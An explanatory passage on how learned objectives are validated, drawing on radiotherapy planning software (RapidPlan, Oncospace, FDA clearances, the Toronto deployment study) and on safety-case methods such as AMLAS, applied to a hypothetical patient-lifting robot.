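Clinics often train their models on more plans than the minimum. *Multi‐planner validation of RapidPlan knowledge‐based model for volumetric modulated arc therapy* describes one clinic's prostate model, which was trained on 120 plans. More plans help with unusual patients, whom a small sample can easily miss.

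A clinic can instead train a separate model for an unusual group. Because liver tumours vary so much in size and position, *Knowledge-based IMRT planning for individual liver cancer patients* compared a general model trained on 60 patients with a specific one trained on 30 patients of similar anatomy. Narrow models can fail on other cases, however. One trained only on cancers of the larynx is likely to fail on a cancer higher in the throat, so someone has to decide which model suits each patient.

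Researchers also disagree about whether to discard unusual plans. The team that trained models for three cancers removed every outlier, reasoning that a large number of them makes new plans worse. The liver study cites earlier work in which removing outliers made no significant difference. A robot maker would also have to decide whether to discard the nurse's hurried lift, and that decision would matter more with ten demonstrations instead of 60.

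### Moving a model to another hospital

Hospitals differ in how they draw organs on a scan and in what doses they accept, so a model trained at one hospital may not work at another. In *Planning comparison of five automated treatment planning solutions*, researchers used a RapidPlan model that one hospital had trained on 83 head and neck plans at a second hospital. The hospitals defined organs differently, and the researchers had to merge several of the second hospital's organ outlines before the model would work at all. A learned reward could fail in a similar way if one hospital's robot measured pressure over the whole back and another's measured it only at the shoulder blades.

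Oncospace is a planning aid that the FDA cleared in April 2025. Its developers trained it on plans from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, then compared its predictions with the actual doses at other institutions. According to Innolitics, their benchmark was an average error of 5% of the prescribed dose.

| Cancer and test site | Patients | Organs within 5% | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
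| Head and neck, second institution | 265 | 9 of 12 | At most 9% |
| Head and neck, third institution | 27 | 10 of 12 | At most 8% |
| Prostate, third institution | 40 | 4 of 6 | 15.9% |

With a prescription of 60 gray, an error of 15.9% is about 9.5 gray. The developers had drawn on 1,785 patients with pelvic cancers, so a shortage of examples probably did not cause the error. The hospitals' practices may differ, in which case more plans from Johns Hopkins would not have helped.

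Adapting a model with local data may work better. *Next-Generation Advances in Prostate Cancer Imaging and Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a 2025 review, describes *transfer learning*, in which developers adjust an existing model using a few cases from the new hospital. It cites a study in which researchers accurately recalibrated a dose-prediction model for prostate treatment this way.

### What the FDA saw, and what it left to hospitals

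The FDA publishes the manufacturer's summary of each 510(k) submission. RapidPlan's predecessor first appears in Varian Medical Systems' *510(k) Summary Eclipse Treatment Planning System* (2013) as "Dose-Volume Histogram (DVH) Estimation". It takes up one line in a table of changes that also lists a new database and support for another company's treatment machines. Varian reported that its tests showed the software met its design requirements, and that qualified staff had validated it under clinically representative conditions. The summary doesn't give the accuracy of the estimates or the number of training plans.

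A year later Varian renamed the feature RapidPlan and listed it among the significant changes in Eclipse 13.5. The evidence in the summary for that version, which Innolitics reproduces, was again software testing. Varian concluded that no known faults remained in its two most serious categories, "Safety Intolerable or Customer Intolerable". In December 2024 the FDA cleared Eclipse 18.1, and that submission also included no clinical tests.

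Varian can't test a RapidPlan model that a clinic trains on its own patients, because the model doesn't exist when Varian applies for clearance. The FDA cleared the tool that learns the objectives, for use by "trained medical professionals", and left them to judge what it learns. Clinics can also retrain their models without a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA database, Eclipse had no such plan when the agency cleared an earlier version in 2018.

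Developers that supply a finished model have published more evidence. The Radiation Planning Assistant, from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, uses RapidPlan's estimates with objectives that its developers set in advance. The FDA cleared it in 2023 after receiving comparisons of its plans with clinical plans from five sites. The main criterion required the share of plans meeting accepted dose limits to differ by no more than five percentage points between the software and the clinicians.

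The test was fairly lenient. If an organ had several dose limits, only one had to satisfy the criterion. The chest-wall comparison used 46 patients, so five percentage points is just over two people. Some results still did not meet the criterion, with differences of 6% to 13% for organs such as the bladder and bowel in one group of cervical cancer plans. The developers attributed these differences to the software's cautious outlines of the organs. The FDA cleared the product, but its conditions of use require every plan to go into the hospital's own planning system for review, editing and a final dose calculation.

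Oncospace's developers also tested complete plans, comparing those made with Oncospace against the original clinical plans for 20 patients with chest cancers, 17 with abdominal cancers and only 5 with gynaecological cancers. Tumour coverage did not differ significantly, and the Oncospace plans gave significantly lower average doses to nine organs. Innolitics infers the acceptance criteria from the results, so it is unclear whether the developers fixed them beforehand.

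### When the chosen plan treats a patient

McIntosh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians treating prostate cancer at Princess Margaret would use plans from a machine-learning system. Each physician saw a machine plan and a human plan for the same patient, without knowing which was which, and judged whether each was acceptable and which was better. The choice had no consequences in the simulation phase, but in the deployment phase the patient received the chosen plan. The study included 100 patients, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a statement from UHN, the hospital group that runs Princess Margaret. The results are in the study's abstract, which cancer.fr reprints.

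| | Simulation | Deployment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plan acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The system also cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47.

The researchers concluded that simulated evaluation, even by experts who don't know which plan is which, may not predict what happens when a patient's care is at stake. Physicians may examine plans more closely or become more conservative when the result matters. The study doesn't show which, and it measured physicians' choices, not cures or side effects. Either way, a robot maker who asks nurses to rate lifts of a mannequin should expect them to approve a smaller share of lifts of their own patients.

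### Why approval was workable

Clinicians review the whole plan before treatment starts. Even when planning takes 47 hours, they have time to reject a plan and make another, and a bad objective mostly creates extra work for the hospital. A robot adjusts its grip many times a second, so nobody can approve each adjustment.

Hospitals can also calculate and measure the dose beforehand. ClearCalc, a checking program that the FDA cleared in December 2025, recalculates the dose independently of the planning system. It can also compare the planned dose with readings from a detector on the treatment machine. For each point, the usual test looks for a nearby point where

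√((dose difference / 3%)² + (distance / 3 mm)²) ≤ 1

A difference of 2% at a distance of 2 mm gives 0.94 and passes, while 2.5% at 2.5 mm gives 1.18 and fails. These checks show that the machine will deliver the plan as written, but they can't show that the plan spares the right organ, which the physician has to judge. Radiotherapy thus separates verification from validation and does both for each patient.

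The local clinic also commissions its own model. It chooses the training plans, tests the model on other patients and decides whether to use it. The table shows how much of this could be done for a patient-lifting robot.

| Safeguard in radiotherapy | Patient-lifting robot |
|---|---|
| A clinician approves the complete plan | A nurse could approve the intended lift, but not the robot's reactions during it |
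| Software calculates the dose in advance | A simulator can estimate forces, but not what a frightened patient will do |
| Staff measure the beams with no patient present | Staff can try the lift on a mannequin, which doesn't grab the rail |
| Physicists and clinicians commission the local model | Few wards have anyone trained to test a learned reward |
| Rejecting a plan costs time | Rejecting a lift halfway leaves the patient in the air |

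The first row suggests a practical compromise. Before each lift, the robot could display its path, the places where it will hold the patient and the expected pressures. The nurse could then reject a lift that is too fast, as a physician rejects a plan with too much dose to the bladder. The learned reward would shape only the proposal. Engineers would need another way to certify the robot's responses to a slip or a sudden movement, when the trade-off between speed and pressure matters most.

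### Less human input

Recent systems need less work from planners. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* (2025) describes a workflow that produced clinically feasible plans with one click, with results within the normal variation between human investigators. But recently cleared products still include human review. RayStation "proposes" plans that authorised users must review and approve before treatment, according to Innolitics. Oncospace also leaves it to people to accept or change its goals.

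The reviewer's role can still shrink. Users of MD Anderson's software can't easily edit its more complex plans, so if they dislike one, they have to delete it and start again in their own system. This gives busy clinics an incentive to accept mediocre plans.

In the 2021 Toronto results, physicians judged 14% of machine plans unacceptable during the deployment phase. Without review, about one patient in seven could have received a plan that their physician would have refused. Not every such plan would have caused harm, and newer systems may do better. But at the same rate, a robot performing 20 lifts a day without review would carry out about three unacceptable ones.

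A hospital could save effort by reviewing only the plans whose doses fall outside the model's predicted range. This would catch plans that are poor by the standards of past cases. It would work worst for patients unlike those in the training set, because the predicted range would be unreliable for them.

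## What should the evidence for a learned objective contain?

Nobody can approve a robot's movements one by one, the way a physician approves a radiotherapy plan, so its maker has to justify the objective before the lift begins. The maker will have very different kinds of evidence, such as a bound on policy loss, a few thousand trials and a certificate for the protective stop. An *assurance case* sets out how this evidence fits together and why it justifies using the machine. Engineers often call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

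*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot never presses on a patient's neck with more than 15 newtons". *Evidence* establishes facts, such as the forces that sensors recorded during 3,000 lifts of a mannequin. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it must explain why lifts of a mannequin are a good guide to lifts of people, which a test report alone would leave to the reader.

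Wagner and Carlan (2024) call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. They point out that validity and soundness can both change over time. If the hospital buys slipperier sheets, the argument about the robot may stop being sound, even though the robot hasn't changed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-developed method of building such a case for a machine-learning component is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each producing part of the argument.

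| Stage | What the maker does | Example for patient lifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decides which of the machine's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, given the other safeguards | Limit pressure on the back, with a nurse at the stop button |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements | A maximum pressure, on dry and slippery sheets |
| 3. Data | Specifies what the data must contain, then collects separate sets for training, internal tests and verification | Lifts from every bed height in use |
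| 4. Learning | Trains candidates, logs each decision and picks the best | Choose between two learned policies |
| 5. Verification | Has an independent team test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen | Start lifts from awkward positions |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole machine and logs errors | Lift mannequins on a real ward |

The method produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports 34 items of evidence. The requirements that enter stage 1 have to come from a safety analysis of the whole machine. York has separate eight-stage guidance for that analysis, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. The maker of a hospital robot could also use the NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance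 of Machine Learning*.

In stage 3, the maker sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, so its impressive reported accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would work for women. A requirement for balance, written before anyone collected the data, would have exposed the problem.

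They also insist that developers not see the verification data. If developers learn that the robot failed when a patient grabbed the left rail, they can train it on that one case, and it may still fail when a patient grabs the right rail or the nurse's arm.

### When the requirements come out of the data

AMLAS puts requirements in stage 2 and data in stage 3 because the requirements determine what data to collect. In one of its examples, software draws boxes around pedestrians, and each box must be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the person. Anyone can then check whether an image is labelled accurately enough to test this requirement.

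In inverse reinforcement learning, the data come before the requirement. The maker records nurses, then infers from the recordings how much pressure a faster lift is worth. Nobody can use that requirement to check whether ten demonstrations are complete and accurate, because the requirement is supposed to come from the demonstrations.

Hawkins and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a learned component and what engineers manage to write down. They note that developers like to leave requirements implicit in the data, and that this is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents.

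The reversal affects only the trade-offs, since engineers can still write limits on force beforehand. AMLAS allows a return to earlier stages, so the maker could go through them twice. On the first pass, the software infers the weights, and nurses study the resulting lifts. They might then write a rule such as "a patient who can't breathe lying flat must be upright within 20 seconds, even if this means more pressure on the back". On the second pass, the maker collects new data to test that rule. This restores the usual order for any trade-off that nurses can put into words, but the rest would still exist only as weights.

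### Reinforcement learning, and what NASA left open

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to machines that learn by maximising a reward, and tries it on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

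In stage 4, the engineers write the reward by hand, using the requirements. A reward inferred from demonstrations would have to come earlier, as a product of the data. Even a hand-written reward influences which situations the machine explores during training, so the two stages overlap, and Imrie and colleagues leave that overlap to future work.

In 500 missions with random starting points, the vehicle reached its goal 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 missions that began close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the researchers advised returning to stage 3. The targeted test was worth running, but the random test was also less reassuring than it looks. With 500 missions, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate of about 57%. The 20-step limit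 applies to each mission, and many missions could have exceeded it even though the average was 15.5.

An error in the paper also shows why someone independent should read formal specifications. The printed formulas swap two labels, so as written they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and to reach its goal in at most 10%. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so this is probably a misprint. The same error in a robot's actual specification could lead a verification program to approve the wrong behaviour.

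The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) observes in SCSC-153B, its assurance objectives for autonomous systems, that training data encode requirements only implicitly, so neither stakeholders nor developers can review those requirements directly. The maker therefore has to argue why this dataset suits this behaviour. For reinforcement learning, SCSC treats the reward as the expression of desired performance and warns of loopholes that a machine could exploit. It suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, but admits that maintaining two would be expensive.

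Some of SCSC's advice would suit a robot that keeps learning on the ward. Software could check that each new demonstration is similar enough to earlier ones before the robot learns from it, and could compare the reward in use with the one from training. SCSC also notes that old tests provide less confidence as updates accumulate, and recommends repeating a minimum set of tests after every update. In 2022 it described its objectives as not yet "proven through use", and it has since issued a newer edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

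*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists the evidence that the US Federal Aviation Administration might ask for. The list covers requirements, data, the choice and performance of the model, its conversion into working software, its integration into the aircraft, and checks on each of these. The report defines evidence as a record from development together with a verifiable factual statement. By that definition, a folder of ten recordings becomes evidence only when the maker attaches a statement such as "two of the ten patients had a stiff hip".

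The NASA report covers fixed neural networks trained on labelled examples, not reinforcement learning. It also assumes that someone has validated what the component is supposed to do, which is the point in dispute for a learned objective. It leaves for a future revision how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. A certifier therefore has good lists of what evidence to ask for, but no agreed number of demonstrations, raters or trials that counts as enough.

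### Treating demonstrations as a requirements document

If ten demonstrations replace a written requirement, engineers should control them as carefully as they would the document. A requirements document has authors, reasons and a version number, and people can challenge any line of it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that specifications evolve in numbered versions together with the model, its training data and the evidence from use. Engineers should version each set of demonstrations in the same way, so that an investigator can find out which ten recordings produced the reward a robot was using on a given day.

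The record should start with the training and experience of the experts who gave the demonstrations, and any injury that affects how they lift. It should also explain how the maker found them and whom it turned down. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) used trained clinicians who bathed human subjects, which is a much better basis for a hospital robot than using laboratory staff.

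The number of experts matters as well as the number of recordings. *HHI-Assist* (2025), a dataset of people physically helping others, contains 389 demonstrations of moving someone from lying to sitting on a bed. Only 11 to 13 pairs performed them, about 30 to 35 each. The recordings provide plenty of information about how those pairs move, but much less about how other carers would perform the same task.

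Moorman and colleagues plan to publish demonstration data that includes plain-language descriptions of each task, three-dimensional scans of the objects, the paths of the robot's joints, participants' speech, and video from two viewpoints. Speech could be particularly useful, because a nurse who mutters "mind your shoulder" gives a reason for a movement that can't be found in the joint angles. For patient lifting, the maker should also record contact forces and ask each nurse afterwards why they slowed down or changed grip. A five-minute interview could establish whether a nurse lifted slowly for the patient's comfort or because of their own sore shoulder.

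The maker should also list which conditions varied across the demonstrations and which did not. In *Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning*, an operator gave nine demonstrations, three at each of three bed heights (59, 65 and 71 cm). The tests used heights of 56, 62 and 68 cm, so only the lowest was outside the demonstrated range. The patient was always the same 8 kg mannequin, lying on its back with its legs bent. The demonstrations are reasonable evidence about bed height, but they provide no evidence about an 80 kg person who resists.

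Ten demonstrations can leave out most of the combinations of conditions a machine may face. Suppose the bed has three heights, the patient has one of three builds, and the patient may lie still, grab the rail or start to slide. The patient may or may not have a stiff hip, and the wheelchair may be on the left or the right. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, of which ten demonstrations can include at most ten. However, nine carefully planned demonstrations are enough to include every *pair* of conditions at least once, such as a heavy patient with a high bed, or a stiff hip with a patient who slides. Ten lifts of whichever patients happened to be on the ward would probably miss many of those pairs.

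If the maker excludes a demonstration, such as a nurse's hurried lift, the record should include the recording and the reason for excluding it. The record should also list hazards that nobody demonstrated, such as a patient fainting.

Finally, the record should list the assumptions used to turn the recordings into a reward, since each is effectively part of the specification. These are the features, the discount factor, how consistently the nurses act, the other actions open to them (such as using a hoist), and the prior.

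### How far do experts disagree?

Makers often speak of "expert demonstrations" as if all experts would have done much the same. Medical studies suggest otherwise. They usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a 2026 study, doctors read heart traces to detect heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether written medical answers could endanger patients. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, four clinical raters in Nigeria scored answers to patients' questions.

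| Raters | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five emergency specialists | Heart traces | 0.40 |
| Five emergency residents (doctors in training) | The same heart traces | 0.09 |
| Ear, nose and throat consultants | Danger to patients | 0.42 |
| Four clinical raters | Safety of answers | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| The same four raters | Overall preference | 0.72 to 0.77 |

None of these studies is about lifting patients, and nurses may agree more about a physical skill they all learned in similar courses. But two patterns are relevant to a robot maker. The specialists agreed with one another far better than the residents did, so the choice of who counts as an expert can change how consistent the data are. The Nigerian raters agreed less about safety than about anything else they scored, so evidence that nurses broadly like the robot's lifts doesn't show that they agree about which lifts are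 dangerous.

Kappa can also be alarmingly low when raters agree on most cases. When the ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether an answer would have influenced their own decision, they agreed in 91.7% of cases, yet kappa was −0.028. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the ratings being nearly all the same. For rare hazards, however, a low kappa can be a real warning. Suppose two nurses each watch the same 100 lifts and mark four as unsafe, but never the same four. They agree on 92% of the lifts but disagree about every lift that either considers unsafe, and kappa is −0.04. The maker should report percentage agreement and kappa, along with how many of the lifts marked unsafe were marked by both nurses.

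Disagreement among the people who label training data carries over into the models trained on it. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, had 11 intensive-care consultants label the same cases and trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. When they ran the 11 models on patients from another hospital, the average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255. The output a hospital got from one of these models would therefore depend on which consultant's labels it was trained on.

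Pooling recordings from several experts can produce a reward that matches none of them. Suppose one nurse always lifts slowly and another always lifts quickly, and the maker combines equal numbers of their recordings. Under the Boltzmann model, equal frequencies mean equal values, so the software infers a penalty on pressure of exactly 0.25, which makes the two lifts equally valuable even though each nurse consistently chooses one. The maker should label each recording with the nurse who made it and infer a reward for each nurse before combining the rewards.

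How experts settle their disagreements also matters. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images of the eye. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of by majority vote. For lifts, nurses could watch the recordings they disagree about, discuss them, and write down the reason for each decision. Those reasons may be more useful to a certifier than the final labels.

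### A worked case with ten demonstrations

The following case is an illustration with invented details. It isn't an existing scheme, and no regulator has endorsed it.

A maker wants to sell the patient-lifting robot to hospitals. Five nurses from three hospitals have given two demonstrations each, with volunteers acting as patients because it would be wrong to let a real patient slide. Nine of the ten lifts cover every pair of the conditions counted earlier, and the tenth is a repeat of one of those nine by a different nurse. The maker has inferred weights for progress and pressure and frozen them.

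The top claim is that *the robot is acceptably safe for moving adults from bed to wheelchair on wards like those in the record, with a trained nurse beside it*. Five sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed safeguards limit force and speed, whatever the reward favours | Failure-rate calculation for the protective stop, and verification of the safety layer | A limit that suits most patients may injure a frail one |
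| 2. The demonstrations show good practice in the conditions of use | Records of nurses, conditions and deleted recordings, and ratings of all ten lifts by other nurses | Volunteers may react differently from patients |
| 3. The learned weights match the trade-offs that competent nurses would make | Value at risk under several models of the expert, relearning without each nurse in turn, and a review by 20 other nurses | Five nurses may share a habit, and two features may miss something important |
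| 4. The robot acts well by those weights | 3,000 mannequin lifts without excessive force, including starts chosen by an outside team | Mannequins don't struggle |
| 5. Someone will notice if any of this stops being true | Logs, injury reports, and a named person who can withdraw the robot | Skin damage may appear days later |

The first sub-claim is meant to prevent the worst injuries even if the objective is wrong, the next three to address harm the robot could do within its limits, and the last to keep the case up to date.

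The third sub-claim is the weakest. If one competent nurse in five would make a noticeably different trade-off, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five demonstrators is such a nurse. It is also hard to tell whether a choice reflects the nurse's style or the situation, because the design included only one case of two nurses attempting the same lift. Relearning the weights without each nurse in turn helps to show how much one nurse's style affects the objective. If the robot switches from slow to quick lifting when the maker leaves out one nurse, its objective depends on that nurse.

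The outside review provides stronger evidence, but 20 nurses are a small sample. Even if all 20 accept the robot's lifts, as many as 14% of nurses might object (95% upper confidence limit). The reviewers also see only the lifts the maker shows them, so the reviewers or the certifier should choose the situations.

When the maker can't resolve a doubt, the easiest remedy is usually to narrow the claim. No demonstration included a patient who can't breathe lying flat, so the maker should exclude such patients from the top claim until nurses have demonstrated how to lift them.

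The maker should also agree in advance which events would reopen the case.

| Event | Sub-claims affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New beds, new sheets or a new group of patients | 2, 3 and 4 | Check the record, then add demonstrations and trials |
| Relearned weights or a retrained policy | 3 and 4 | Repeat the review and the trials, unless an authorised change plan specifies other tests |
| A supplier updates a pre-trained network or a sensor | 1, 3 and 4 | Stop the update from reaching robots until the maker has tested it |
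| A demonstrator turns out to have had a sore shoulder | 2 and 3 | Relearn the weights without that nurse |
| The protective stop acts more often than in trials | 1 and 4 | Find the cause before further use |
| Nurses often interrupt lifts that are within the limits | 3 | Ask why, and review the weights |

The last event deserves particular attention because no sensor would register a fault. Frequent interruptions may be the only sign that the robot is pursuing the wrong objective.

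### Can an assurance case mislead the people who write it?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, the people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork to confirm it.

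Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format encourages such mistakes. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which is called confirmation bias. Leveson recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

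A learned objective creates more opportunities for this bias. The maker chooses the nurses, the features, the model of the expert and which recordings to delete, and could adjust any of them in good faith until the bound on policy loss passes. The finished case would present only the final choices.

One reply is to have someone independent challenge the case. AMLAS does this within the company by separating the verification team from the developers. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outside organisations check whether each case is complete and its evidence authentic. Formal independence isn't enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do its job properly. A challenger also needs access to the raw demonstrations, enough time, and a contract that doesn't depend on approving the case.

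Another reply is to write the doubts into the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides standard forms for "argument defeaters" (reasons why an argument might fail) and for recording confidence in the evidence. For the third sub-claim, a defeater might be "the nurses lifted slowly because the volunteers were heavy, not to make them comfortable". The maker has to answer it with evidence, narrow the claim or leave it visibly unanswered. This makes a known problem harder to ignore, but it doesn't help with doubts that nobody thought of.

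Some researchers also want to measure confidence in the whole case. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the top claim is true if they all are. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false is no more than the sum of the five doubts, or 25%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 75%. If the assessor is only 70% confident in the third sub-claim, that minimum falls to 50%. The calculation shows how small doubts add up, but its inputs are mostly judgements. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence, some much more elaborate than this one, and showed that they can give implausible results.

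Recent work focuses on keeping the safety case up to date. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional ones depend on stable designs and known ways of failing, which many AI systems lack. They propose linking claims to live measurements and storing each approved version in a registry. They also note that developers often justify an AI system as no worse than current practice, even though nobody certified current practice. The comparison with nurses has this weakness, since few hospitals know how often manual lifts injure someone. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it's a limited guide to a machine that can drop a patient.

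A certifier could apply Leveson's advice at modest cost by asking for a second, opposing case. The maker would pay an outside team to argue that the learned objective is wrong, and would give the team the demonstrations, the reward and a simulator. The team would search for lifts that score highly under the reward but that experienced nurses reject. The third sub-claim fails if the team finds such a lift in an afternoon. Finding none after several months of serious effort would be better evidence than another hundred routine lifts.
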